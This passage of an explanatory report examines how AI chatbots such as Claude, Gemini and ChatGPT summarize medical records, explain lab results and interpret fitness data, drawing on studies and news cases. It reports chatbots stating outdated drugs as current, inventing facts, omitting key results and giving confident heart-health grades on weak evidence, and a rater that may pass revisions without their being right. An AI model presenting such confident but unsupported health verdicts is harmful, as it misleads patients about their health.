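|---|---|---|
| Confused timeline | 1.6–4.8% | 4.8–6.3% |
| Facts not grounded in the record | 1.9–3.3% | 1.8–2.3% |
| Contradiction missed | 0.5–1.4% | 0.9–3.2% |
| Missing data not noticed | 0.8–2.0% | 0.4–1.5% |

Timeline errors were the most common problem, and full notes made them more frequent. The automated rater flagged them in 69 answers based on profiles and 162 based on notes. The study reports the rate with notes as 5.74%, but 162 out of 2,257 answers is 7.2%, so the exact rate is uncertain. At either rate, someone who asked 20 questions would get at least one such error on average. The patients averaged eight chronic conditions, so a healthier person with a shorter record might see fewer errors.

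In one case, a woman who had broken her hip asked in July 2020 whether she needed blood tests before her next appointment. During her hospital stay in May, doctors had replaced her blood pressure drugs with metoprolol and losartan. She was back on her original drugs by June, according to her outpatient notes, but Gemini still described metoprolol and losartan as her current treatment. Such errors are easy to make because a hospital stay produces detailed notes, while a return to the old drugs may take up one line.

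Another patient asked in February 2022 whether she could take sinus medication while pregnant. Gemini told her she was 18 to 19 weeks along, which matched neither of the two conflicting estimates in her record. One put her at almost 17 weeks at the time, and the other at between 11 and 12. A sound answer would have pointed out the conflict and asked her about it.

Gemini also attached real facts to the wrong date or person. It dated an ultrasound finding to June 2019, but the scan took place on June 19, 2023. The year 2019 appeared in the record next to an older Pap smear, and the "19" in the scan's date may have contributed to the error. In other answers, Gemini attributed a relative's illness to the patient.

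Another error was in arithmetic. One record listed a drug as 150 mg tablets, two at a time, twice a day, which is 600 mg a day. Gemini reported 1,200 mg, although it had copied the tablet size and schedule correctly. A reader who checked only those details against the record would have missed the mistake.

Clinicians described another problem as tunnel vision. When asked how to treat skin redness, Gemini covered only causes related to conditions in the patient's profile: hand dermatitis, lymphedema (swelling from trapped fluid) and allergic reactions. Clinicians flagged the answer as potentially harmful because it left out other causes and did not tell the patient to see a doctor for a diagnosis. The four-step argument does not account for this risk of personal context. A new symptom may be unrelated to anything in the record, and a model given the record may be less likely to include unrelated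 causes in its answer.

### Asking the model to check its work

Sayres and colleagues also tried correcting answers automatically. When the automated rater flagged an answer based on full notes, another model revised it, and the rater graded the new version. Timeline errors fell from 162 to 4 and missed contradictions from 66 to 10. Ungrounded facts fell less, from 57 to 23, a 60% reduction, although the figure in the paper's discussion is 89%.

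These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the same rater found the faults and decided whether the revision had fixed them, so a revised answer could satisfy the rater without being right. The rater and the clinicians also disagreed about what mattered. Clinicians rated spotting abnormal readings as irrelevant to about 60% of the questions, while the rater did so for 21%. The researchers intended the correction as a test of whether an automatic process could identify and resolve the errors at all, not as a finished remedy.

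Automated checkers can also miss most errors of one kind even when their total count looks right. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compared an AI judge with human reviewers in finding timing errors in events that a system had extracted from 52 clinical notes. The judge found 602 errors and the humans found 608. But the humans found 175 cases in which the system had attached too specific a time to a long-standing fact, and the judge missed 169 of them. Most involved drugs the patient was already taking before entering the hospital. A judge with that weakness could easily approve a summary that gives the wrong dates for a patient's drugs.

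Omissions are even harder to check automatically, because a checker can compare each statement in a summary with the record, but a missing fact leaves no statement to compare. The title of another paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), describes this problem.

### What summaries leave out

Studies of summaries written for doctors suggest that omissions are more common than inventions. In 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego commented on 147 summaries from a tool built into Epic's record software. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71 comments were positive, 46 were about missing information and 5 were about false information. One summary left out a patient's evaluation for a kidney transplant, even though it was in one of the notes the tool had read. Another described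 the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "moderate" when the cardiologist had written "severe".

The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens at once, so it did not receive some notes. The physicians also commented freely rather than checking every line, so they may have missed errors of both kinds. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 emergency visits more systematically and found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries and hallucinations in 42%, with low potential for harm on average.

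Newer models still leave out important information. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a detector on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would include in a summary. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 admissions and used the detector to find important sentences that the summaries didn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidates for each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions.

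That number depends heavily on the method. Requiring both clinicians to agree could only have lowered it, and reviewing more than ten candidates might have raised it. When Lin and colleagues used a language model instead of their detector to judge importance, the clinicians confirmed 3.3 omissions per summary. By either count, a summary that reads well may lack several facts a doctor would want.

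Clinicians in Stanford's hospital system can ask questions about a patient's record through a tool called ChatEHR. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 719 summaries that the tool produced in everyday use. On average, each contained 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half had at most one such error. In an earlier pilot, the errors mostly involved the order of events, numbers, who had done what, and the overall purpose of a patient's care. The method split each summary into claims and checked them against the record, so it could not count omissions.

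Doctors also make mistakes when they summarize. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records and found 12 errors in the clinicians' summaries and 11 in the AI's. Raters gave the AI summary the higher overall score in 25 of 70 cases. Only one of the AI's errors was labeled a hallucination. The AI correctly reported that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug, but it made up a plausible reason, that the disease was getting worse. In fact, the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't been done yet.

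Most of these tools serve readers who know what a complete history looks like and can open the original notes. Stanford also trains its users to verify the tool's output. A patient reading a summary at home is less likely to notice that a kidney transplant evaluation is missing, unless they remember it.

### What researchers have tested on Claude

Researchers have tested Claude on related kinds of medical summary. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) changed terms in radiology reports, such as body parts and expressions of certainty, and checked whether summaries for patients reflected the changes. A model fails this test if it writes what is typical of such reports instead of what is in the altered one. MedGemma, Qwen 3 and GPT-5-mini reflected the changes more reliably than the other models, which included Claude Sonnet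 4.5. MedGemma also scored highest for factual faithfulness, but it was the model doing the scoring.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on summaries of clinical trials. One person scored 51 summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the biggest problem, with an average score of 1.55, and the three models performed about equally. Summaries for patients scored slightly worse than those for other readers, perhaps because plain language requires more paraphrasing. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and had only one annotator, but it is a reason for caution about a feature meant to put medical records into plain language.

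Neither study involved a patient's full history. No one appears to have published a test of Claude summarizing records it retrieved through HealthEx or Function. Nobody has reported how often, in such summaries, it presents an old drug as current, invents a result, omits something important or fails to mention a gap. Google's study can't provide those rates because it tested a different model and supplied the notes as continuous text in date order, whereas Claude may receive only part of a record.

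### A stopped drug that is still on the list

*EHRSummarizer (2026)*, a design for summarizing records in FHIR format, recommends testing with discontinued drugs, duplicate orders, old diagnoses and repeated measurements. A small invented record shows why such cases are difficult. In January 2026, a 67-year-old woman asks for a summary of these entries:

| Date | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Primary care clinic | High blood pressure. Lisinopril 10 mg daily, status "active" |
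| August 2024 | Cardiologist's note | Dry cough, probably from lisinopril. Stop lisinopril, start losartan |
| August 2024 | Cardiologist's drug list | Losartan 50 mg daily, status "active" |
| May 2025 | Primary care note | Possible reaction to amoxicillin, mild rash |
| November 2025 | Hospital laboratory | Potassium 5.6 mmol/L (range 3.5–5.1), repeat advised |

A faulty summary might read:

> You have high blood pressure, for which you take lisinopril 10 mg and losartan 50 mg daily. You are allergic to amoxicillin. Your most recent blood test was in November 2025.

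The summary is short and clear, and a checker could trace nearly all of it to an entry. Even the statement about lisinopril has a source, because the primary care clinic never updated its list. But the woman might conclude that she should be taking both drugs. Doctors generally avoid that combination because it can raise potassium and harm the kidneys, and the summary omits that her potassium is already high. It also reports a possible reaction as an allergy, which could lead a doctor to avoid a useful antibiotic.

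A sound summary would be longer:

> You have high blood pressure, and your current drug for it appears to be losartan 50 mg daily. Your cardiologist stopped lisinopril in August 2024 because of a cough, but your primary care clinic still lists it as active. I recommend confirming with your doctor or pharmacist which drug you should be taking. A note from May 2025 mentions a mild rash as a possible reaction to amoxicillin. In November 2025, your potassium was 5.6, above the laboratory's range, and the laboratory advised a repeat test. The connected records contain no repeat result, so I recommend asking your doctor soon whether you still need one.

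This version keeps the doubt about amoxicillin, explains the conflict over lisinopril and identifies what is missing. It gives no cause for her high potassium. Losartan could be the cause, but no clinician in the record has said so.

To summarize the patient's medications accurately, Claude would need the cardiologist's note as well as the drug lists, because the lists alone show lisinopril and losartan as active prescriptions. Removing duplicates would not help, since these are different drugs. Without the cardiologist's records, Claude would find only lisinopril and would have no reason to doubt that the prescription was current.

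## Explaining test results

A summary has to cover a whole record, but a question about a test result often starts with one number. Suppose a 38-year-old man has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, and the laboratory's range is 0.7 to 1.3. A year ago, his result was 1.1. If he asks Claude about it, Claude could try to answer four questions, each of which needs more information than the one before:

| Question | What Claude needs | Answer |
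|---|---|---|
| What does the test measure? | The test's name | A waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood |
| Is the value out of range? | The value, its unit and the laboratory's range | Yes, slightly high |
| Has it really changed? | An earlier result, and how much the test normally varies | Probably, since 27% is more than creatinine usually varies by chance |
| What does it mean for him? | His symptoms, drugs, habits, other results and reason for the test | His kidneys may be working less well, or he may have started taking creatine |

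Creatine, a supplement many people take for strength training, breaks down into creatinine, so it can raise the result without harming the kidneys. His record probably doesn't mention it, so Claude would have to ask. Even if he takes it, he could still have kidney disease. His doctor could repeat the test after he stops taking it, or measure cystatin C, a kidney marker that depends much less on muscle.

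HealthEx can supply the two dated values, but Function's January connector could not.

### Reference ranges and treatment thresholds

A reference range usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people's results, so 2.5% of their results fall below it and 2.5% above. An "H" or "L" flag beside a result therefore means the value is unusual, but not necessarily unhealthy.

Laboratories also have trouble deciding whose results to include. *Clinical Reasoning as the Guiding Framework in Medical Biochemical Test Reporting* argues that it may be impossible to set accurate ranges from truly healthy people, because age, sex, pregnancy, genes, environment and many other factors affect results. For example, Jeffrey Linder, who heads general internal medicine at Northwestern University's medical school, said in Michigan Public's *You can order your own blood work now* (2026) that people's blood counts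 can drift out of the normal range as they age, even if they aren't ill.

A treatment threshold is the value at which doctors expect treatment to do more good than harm. It is based on studies of patient outcomes and can differ between patients. An LDL cholesterol of 97 mg/dL isn't flagged on many reports, but doctors usually aim for less than 70 in patients who have had a heart attack. Conversely, when TSH, a thyroid test, is slightly above its range, doctors often repeat the test and wait instead of prescribing a drug.

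Laboratory reports often print both kinds of limit in the same column. The limit of 200 mg/dL for total cholesterol is based on the risk of heart disease, and far more than 2.5% of adults exceed it. Claude would be misreading this limit if it told those adults that their cholesterol was "outside the range for healthy people".

Sometimes the range is missing, and a model has to supply one from memory. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, tested how consistently three older OpenAI models did this. They described a 30-year-old of average build and asked for the normal range of each test, 726,000 times in all. After discarding answers with inconsistent units or the wrong format, they had 246,842 ranges for 47 tests. For the typical test, the standard deviation across requests was about 16% of the average for the upper limit and about 27% for the lower limit.

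GPT-4o's upper limits varied only about a quarter as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so newer models may do better. But some errors were bizarre. One answer multiplied the range for cyclosporin, a transplant drug, by the patient's weight, turning 50–200 ng/mL into 3,500–14,000. Meyer and colleagues recommend that chatbots refuse to interpret results without a reference range. That seems stricter than necessary, because a chatbot can explain what the test measures and ask for the range on the report.

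### Flags on a healthy person's panel

Suppose a healthy person takes *n* tests, each with a 95% range, and the tests are independent, so one result gives no information about the others. Each result has a 0.95 chance of falling within its range, so the chance that they all do is 0.95^*n*, and the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one flag | Average number of flags |
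|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 60 | 95% | 3 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 160 | 99.97% | 8 |

With 160 tests, a healthy person with no flags would be a rarity.

Real tests are not independent. In July 2025, Judith Miller, a 76-year-old in Milwaukee, asked Claude about two flags on her routine blood work, high carbon dioxide and a low anion gap, according to KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You*. Laboratories usually calculate the anion gap by subtracting chloride and carbon dioxide from sodium. If sodium is 140 and chloride is 103, a rise in carbon dioxide from 25 to 32 lowers the gap from 12 to 5. Miller's high carbon dioxide may therefore have caused both flags.

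Links between tests don't change the average number of flags, because each test still flags 5% of healthy people. They make flags cluster, so more people have none and more have several. If 20 tests consisted of ten pairs that were always flagged together, a healthy person's chance of at least one flag would fall from 64% to 40%, but the average would still be one.

Limits based on risk, like the one for cholesterol, push the number of flags up. So does real illness.

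Function's 160 or more tests a year suggest about eight false flags per healthy member. Superpower, a rival testing company, says on its comparison page that this number of tests includes a follow-up blood draw that repeats about 60 of the same markers. Superpower has an interest in making Function's panel look smaller, but if it is right, Function tests about 100 different markers. A healthy member should then expect about five false flags from the first draw and about three from the follow-up. Many of the follow-up flags would be on the same markers as before, because a person whose usual level is just outside a range will tend to stay there.

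Pennic reported that more than 80% of Function's members have at least one marker outside the "optimal" range, and presented this as a reason to bring AI to their results. The figure is not evidence that the members are unwell. If each test's normal range covers 95% of healthy people, 32 independent tests are enough to flag at least one result in more than 80% of them. An "optimal" range may be narrower than a laboratory's normal range, which would produce more flags.

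The arithmetic also doesn't show that any particular flag is harmless. Lana McDonald, a 34-year-old teacher in Massachusetts, bought a $99 set of blood tests through Oura, the maker of her sleep-tracking ring. Michigan Public reported that eight results were out of range, including high cholesterol and low hemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells). She then ordered a test of ferritin, which reflects stored iron, and it was low too. Her doctor repeated the tests, got very similar results, and diagnosed anemia. The agreement between low hemoglobin and low ferritin, and between the original and repeat tests, is far more informative than the number of flags.

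### Telling a real change from noise

Two blood tests a month apart will rarely give the same number, even in someone whose health hasn't changed. *Variation in Laboratory Reports* distinguishes two unavoidable sources of random variation. Within-person variation is the body's fluctuation around its own set point. Analytical variation comes from the measurement, because a machine can give slightly different values for the same sample. Laboratories express each as a coefficient of variation, written CVi for the person and CVa for the analysis.

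The reference change value (RCV) combines them into the smallest percentage change that is unlikely to be random:

RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

The last square root gives the random variation in a single result. Multiplying by √2 accounts for comparing two results, each with its own variation. The factor of 1.96 sets the limit so that 95% of purely random differences fall within it.

With a CVa of 3% and a CVi of 6%, a single result varies by √(9 + 36), or about 6.7%. Multiplying by √2 and then by 1.96 gives a limit of about 19% for the change between two results. A rise in total cholesterol from 190 to 210 mg/dL is 10.5%, so it may well be noise. The second result would have to reach about 225 mg/dL to pass the limit.

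Those percentages are realistic. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* gives these figures for one set of laboratory tests:

| Test | CVi | CVa | RCV (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.60% | 1.05% | 3.4% |
| Potassium | 4.60% | 1.40% | 13.3% |
| Glucose | 5.60% | 2.23% | 16.7% |
| Total cholesterol | 5.95% | 1.95% | 17.4% |
| Creatinine | 5.95% | 4.59% | 20.8% |
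| ALT, a liver enzyme | 19.40% | 5.59% | 56.0% |

If Claude described a sodium result and an ALT result as both "up 10% since last year", the description would be accurate but misleading, because a 10% change would be striking for sodium and meaningless for ALT.

The figures also depend on the laboratory. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* uses a CVa of 2.5% and a CVi of 4.7% for creatinine, which gives an RCV of about 15% at the 95% level. An 18% rise would count as a real change by these figures but not by those in the table. The 38-year-old man's 27% rise exceeds both limits. Reports rarely print a laboratory's CVa, so Claude would have to use typical values and should say so.

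The formula has its own weaknesses. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* notes that it assumes the same within-person variation for everyone. It also treats rises and falls as symmetrical, which doesn't work for tests that vary a lot. For direct bilirubin, another liver test, the 95% limit in the delta-check figures is 103%, but no result can fall by more than 100%. A newer method uses logarithms to set separate limits for rises and falls. With the 3% and 6% used above, those limits are about 20% for a rise and about 17% for a fall.

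Multiple testing matters here too. If Function's follow-up draw repeats 60 markers, about three will exceed the 95% limit by chance in a member whose health is stable.

A real change can also be missed when both results are within the reference range. *Prediction interval* describes a hypothetical patient whose glucose rises from 4.22 to 5.11 mmol/L (about 76 to 92 mg/dL) from one day to the next. Both values are within the range, but the 21% rise is larger than expected from the patient's own earlier results. The cause might be something ordinary, such as eating breakfast before the second test.

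For some tests, people differ much more from each other than each person varies over time. The reference range is therefore wide, and one person's result can change a lot without leaving it. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, advises comparing such results with the patient's earlier ones. For example, a small, older woman whose creatinine rises from 0.6 to 1.0 mg/dL may have lost a good deal of kidney function without the result being flagged. Claude can spot this if the connected record includes her earlier results.

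### What a result means for one person

The same flag can be alarming in one person and almost meaningless in another, depending on how likely the disease was before the test. Suppose a test detects 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of people without it. Give it to two groups of 10,000 people:

| | Healthy people, 0.5% with the disease | People with symptoms, 20% with the disease |
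|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 45 | 1,800 |
| False flags | about 498 | 400 |
| Chance that a flagged person has the disease | 8% | 82% |

To explain a flagged result well, Claude needs to know why the person took the test. A doctor usually has a reason for ordering a test, but someone who bought a panel of 100 markers may not have had one.

Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, measured how much such context helps a model. They gave the three models blood counts from 100 patients with blood disorders at a hospital in China, along with each patient's symptoms, examination findings and the doctor's initial suspicion. They then removed the doctor's suspicion and asked for a diagnosis again. The table shows how often each model's top suggestion matched the final diagnosis:

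| Model | With the doctor's suspicion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92% | 77% |
| Grok 4 | 89% | 72% |

Some of the higher scores may come from models repeating the doctor's guess. The lower scores are closer to what a patient at home could expect, but they are probably still too high. The researchers chose blood counts with characteristic abnormal patterns and left out normal and subtle ones, so the test could not measure how often a model would alarm a healthy person. They also told the models to act as laboratory experts and forbade disclaimers.

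Four laboratory physicians checked the answers for errors. GPT-5 made up information 12 times when it interpreted the blood analyzer's warning messages. Grok 4 made nine reasoning errors in its advice on what to do next, giving generic recommendations that did not fit the patient's results. All three models sometimes inferred a disease from an isolated result, which is a particularly serious problem when a model reads a large panel.

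### How well models explain results to patients

The most relevant evidence on Claude comes from Stanford Health Care, whose doctors use an AI tool to draft comments on test results. Stanford has confirmed that the tool runs on Claude. *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025) reports that Stanford staff built the tool on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they access through Amazon's cloud service. A physician reviews every draft and edits it if necessary before the patient sees it.

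*Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reported on a pilot that ran from January to March 2025. Of the 244 primary care clinicians who tried the tool, 93 answered a survey. Of the respondents, 72% found it useful for laboratory results and 72% thought it improved the quality of explanations, but only 54% considered it ready for broad use. The median estimate of time saved was 1.1 minutes per result.

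The clinicians' written comments were less favorable about accuracy. Thirteen of the 16 comments on that subject were negative. One clinician wrote that the tool left out some lab results or addressed them incorrectly, and another complained that it skipped important ones. People with complaints may be more likely to write comments, and Shah and colleagues did not count the errors in the drafts, so the pilot gives no error rate. They also did not survey patients. Stanford chose Claude for its speed, its adherence to instructions and its resemblance to clinicians' own comments, none of which guarantees that a draft will mention an important result such as a low sodium.

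*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) also reported omissions. A language model asked to explain the laboratory findings in published case reports identified most of the results but often failed to highlight critical abnormal ones. In a cancer patient's case, it left out a markedly high lactate level, a sign that the tissues may not be getting enough oxygen.

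An earlier experiment shows how much the information given to Claude can matter. HealthTech's *How Generative AI Can Help Clinicians Interpret ABG Test Results* (2024) describes a team that gave Claude 2 50 results from blood gas tests, which measure oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity. The model interpreted fewer than half correctly. After the team clarified how to read the carbon dioxide ranges and supplied reference material, accuracy rose to 75%. Claude 2 is now several generations old, so these scores are out of date.

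In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026), patients at UC San Diego asked GPT-4.1 about their own results in a test version of the MyChart portal, without a doctor in between. The 131 people who completed the survey gave it an average usability score of 81 out of 100, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. Patients with more diagnoses and those without a college degree were more eager to use it again.

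But the researchers did not log the answers or check them systematically, and patient satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking. In the example they describe, a patient whose colonoscopy had found several polyps asked how worried to be. The researchers note that one polyp was benign but large enough to need continued monitoring, and that patients should hear both facts. A patient who heard only that the polyp was benign might still rate the assistant highly.

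Judith Miller was also satisfied. Claude reported nothing alarming about her carbon dioxide and anion gap, and she felt calm while she waited for her doctor. After four weeks and a couple of messages, her doctor repeated the blood work and added a test Miller had suggested. The results were normal, which is consistent with a chance fluctuation in the original results, and Claude's reassurance seems to have been right. Her doctor, who had called the original results fine, may have ordered the extra tests mainly because Miller kept asking.

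None of these studies measured how often Claude misexplains a result from a connected record, or tested whether a model can tell a real change from noise. Cait DesRoches, director of OpenNotes, which promotes patients' access to their records, said in Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI* that there is little research on how well chatbots serve the average patient.

### Seeing results before the doctor does

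Miller had her results a day before her doctor commented on them, which is now normal in the United States. Since April 2021, rules under the 21st Century Cures Act have required providers to make nearly all test results available electronically without delay. Before then, many hospitals held back sensitive results, such as biopsies, until a doctor had reviewed them.

In a 2024 national survey, 58% of adults with recent test results had looked at results in a portal before hearing from their provider (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026, *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*). Of those, 66% said they understood the results well or very well. So about one in five adults with recent tests saw results early and did not feel they understood them well. People who were confident with technology were more likely to report understanding their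 results (77%) than those who were not (53%). Understanding was self-reported, so some people who felt they understood may have been wrong.

Most patients still want early access. For *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (2023), Steitz, Turer and colleagues surveyed portal users at four academic medical centers. Of those who answered the question, 95.7% wanted results as soon as they were available, even if no one had reviewed them. Among people whose results had not been normal, 95.3% did.

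Few respondents (7.5%) said they were more worried after seeing their results, and 46% said they were less worried. Among people with abnormal results, 16.5% reported more worry, compared with 5.0% of people with normal results. These last two percentages are approximate because the two groups add up to more people than took the survey. Fewer than one in five of the people invited responded, and those who did were mostly white and highly educated, so the survey may have missed people who had bad experiences.

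Clinicians are warier. The review *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results* found that they consistently disliked the immediate release of results, especially sensitive ones. At one cancer center, as many as a third of oncologists thought patients should never see results before a consultation.

Early release also seems to create work. *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients* (Steitz, Sulieman and colleagues, 2021) studied Vanderbilt University Medical Center before and after it stopped delaying results. For tests it had previously held back, the share of results that patients saw before their clinicians did rose from 10% to 40%. The median daily number of messages patients sent within six hours of viewing such a result rose from 77.5 to 146. The researchers did not read the messages. Some may have been useful, and others may have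 been questions a plain explanation could have answered.

*Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* reports that patients often ask for a short note in plain language on whether a value is healthy and what it means. Claude can provide one at any hour. It is unclear whether this reduces messages to clinicians. One Stanford clinician had cut back on the AI drafts because patients replied to them with more questions.

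Another approach, proposed as a framework in *Don't Worry, We'll Call You* (Ross, Salmi and Lin, 2026), is to prepare people before the test so that they are less anxious about the results. The evidence that preparation helps is mixed. In the four-center survey, people who had heard the reason for their test beforehand were less worried at two of the centers, but the combined result was not statistically significant.

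### Should healthy people take large panels?

Early release concerns tests that a doctor ordered. Companies such as Function also sell tests directly to people who feel well, and their members may then ask Claude to explain the results.

Function Health argues that heart disease can build for decades and cancer can cause no symptoms until its later stages, so waiting for symptoms wastes time. Mark Hyman, the company's co-founder and chief medical officer, told Michigan Public that repeated testing also shows where a person's health is heading. This argument has some merit, because a person's own earlier results are often a better standard than a population range, and people only have those results if they were tested while well.

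Linder objects that the most likely finding is something indeterminate that causes anxiety and leads to more tests, rather than a clean bill of health or a deadly disease. For example, an older person whose blood count has drifted out of range may end up having a bone marrow biopsy, which is painful and very unlikely to help. For healthy people, he generally recommends a cholesterol test every five years and one-time tests for HIV and hepatitis C, with more tests for those at risk of diabetes.

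Michigan Public also cites a study of such cascades of follow-up tests, which found that the initial test was clinically inappropriate in 33% of cases. By that count, most cascades began with a test that doctors had good reason to order. The study doesn't show how often panels bought by healthy people start a cascade, but they probably create many more chances for one, because false flags add up across many tests.

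The two sides disagree more about what happens after a test result is flagged than about biology. Early detection helps when the disease is real, treatable and likely to cause harm if left alone. Cholesterol often meets those conditions, so Linder tests for it too. The case for testing is weaker when a marker has no agreed treatment. Ricky Bloomfield, chief medical officer of Oura, which also sells blood tests, takes a position between the two. He said Oura chose a small set of tests because there is little evidence that many others benefit the general population.

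Claude's explanations could lead a member to seek too much care or too little. Recommending a doctor's visit for each of the five flags a healthy member might expect would add to the cascade Linder describes, but attributing every slight abnormality to chance would mean dismissing Lana McDonald's hemoglobin result. Claude would do better to say that her hemoglobin is worth following up soon, suggest the ferritin test, and leave her cholesterol for her next appointment.

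McDonald had no symptoms, and her doctor had never ordered blood tests, so her anemia might have gone unnoticed without Oura's panel. She waited two months to see him, and he started her on iron pills. He wasn't concerned about her cholesterol. She still wouldn't recommend buying the panel to anyone whose insurance covers the same tests.

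## Finding patterns in fitness data

A watch takes measurements all day, while a laboratory may test someone's blood only once or twice a year. At launch, Anthropic said that Claude could "detect patterns across fitness and health metrics". A pattern is a regularity that is likely to appear again in new measurements. Bad sleep on three Sundays in a row might be a pattern or a coincidence, and it takes data from more Sundays to tell which.

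People use the word "pattern" for several different claims:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "You averaged 6.4 hours of sleep in October" | Enough recorded nights and correct arithmetic |
| Trend | "Your resting heart rate has fallen since spring" | A change larger than the usual daily variation, measured the same way throughout |
| Association | "You sleep longer on days when you walk more" | Many days with both measurements, and a link that appears again in later days |
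| Cause | "Walking more makes you sleep longer" | An experiment, or strong evidence from other studies |
| Health verdict | "Your heart is in poor shape" | Accurate measurements, and studies linking them to later illness |

Describing fitness data takes only arithmetic, but explaining a pattern's cause or judging someone's health requires information beyond the measurements. A judgment about someone's heart, which is what many people most want, depends on facts that no watch records, such as how often people with similar readings later had heart attacks.

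### A decade of Apple Watch data

In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked ChatGPT and Claude for such a verdict. *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of his column, describes how he gave ChatGPT Health 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements.

He first asked for recommendations and red flags. ChatGPT praised his sleep and activity and advised him to see a doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. Then he asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and ChatGPT gave him an F. It said the grade was based only on device data and offered a more useful one if he connected his medical records. After he connected them, the grade rose to a D. Claude gave his heart health a C.

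Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F. He said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who studies AI in medicine, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless", and Claude had relied on some of the same reasoning.

Both chatbots gave weight to VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. Claude graded Fowler's a D+. Measuring VO2 max properly takes a treadmill and a mask, so the watch only estimates it. Apple says it has validated its fitness measures, but Fowler reports that independent researchers found the estimates too low by 13% on average. At that rate, someone with a true value of 42 would see about 36.5, which could drop them a category on a fitness chart. ChatGPT also emphasized heart rate variability, the variation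 in time between heartbeats, which Topol considered too imprecise to be a main factor in the grade.

The grades also changed when Fowler repeated the question. ChatGPT's ranged from F to B, and Claude's from C to B−. Across conversations, ChatGPT forgot his age, gender and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes didn't use blood tests it could access. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce the wide swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently each time, and it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' answers naturally vary.

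Claude's grades were steadier but not necessarily right, because a model that relies on the same poor estimate every time will give consistently wrong answers.

### When the watch changes

Fowler also asked ChatGPT to chart his heart rate. His resting heart rate swung sharply whenever he got a new watch, which suggests that the watches measured it differently. Apple told him that it keeps improving these measurements. ChatGPT still treated the readings as a clear sign of his health.

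Changing devices is especially harmful to trend analysis. If a watch always reads 13% low, a grade based on its readings will be wrong, but a rise or fall over time will still be visible. Random daily errors mostly cancel out when Claude averages several weeks. But when a new device changes the error partway through the record, the shift can hide a real trend or look like one, and averaging doesn't remove it.

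Suppose a woman's resting heart rate averages 64 beats per minute for two years on one watch and 60 for two years on the next, with no change during either period. A standard straight-line fit to all four years falls by 1.5 beats per minute each year, or 6 in total. That looks like steady improvement, but the only change was a drop of 4 when she switched watches. More data wouldn't fix this, so she would have to tell Claude when she switched and ask it to look for a trend within each period separately.

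The "notable increase" that ChatGPT reported in Fowler's resting heart rate may have had the same cause, though his column doesn't establish that.

### Was a grade a fair request?

One could object that Fowler invited the failure by asking for a grade, since doctors have no agreed definition of a C in heart health and neither chatbot had a correct answer to find. A model has to choose how much weight to give VO2 max relative to cholesterol or blood pressure, and different weights can produce different grades. Both companies also say their products are for preparing for appointments and planning workouts, not for clinical assessment. Fowler liked the results when he requested plots or asked narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children.

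He replies that "How am I doing?" is an obvious question for someone who has just handed over ten years of data. If the chatbots couldn't answer it, they could have refused, as both did when he asked at what age he might die. He seems right. The objection explains why no grade could be correct, but not why both chatbots gave one, backed by a detailed analysis. Claude could instead have described his activity, explained why the VO2 max estimate was weak, and asked for his blood pressure and cholesterol.

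Fowler also faults both chatbots for not suggesting a test of lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease, which his doctor ordered after they discussed a closer look at his heart. That criticism is weaker. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* raises the possibility that the doctor ordered it out of caution and to reassure Fowler, since the doctor had already judged the risk to be low.

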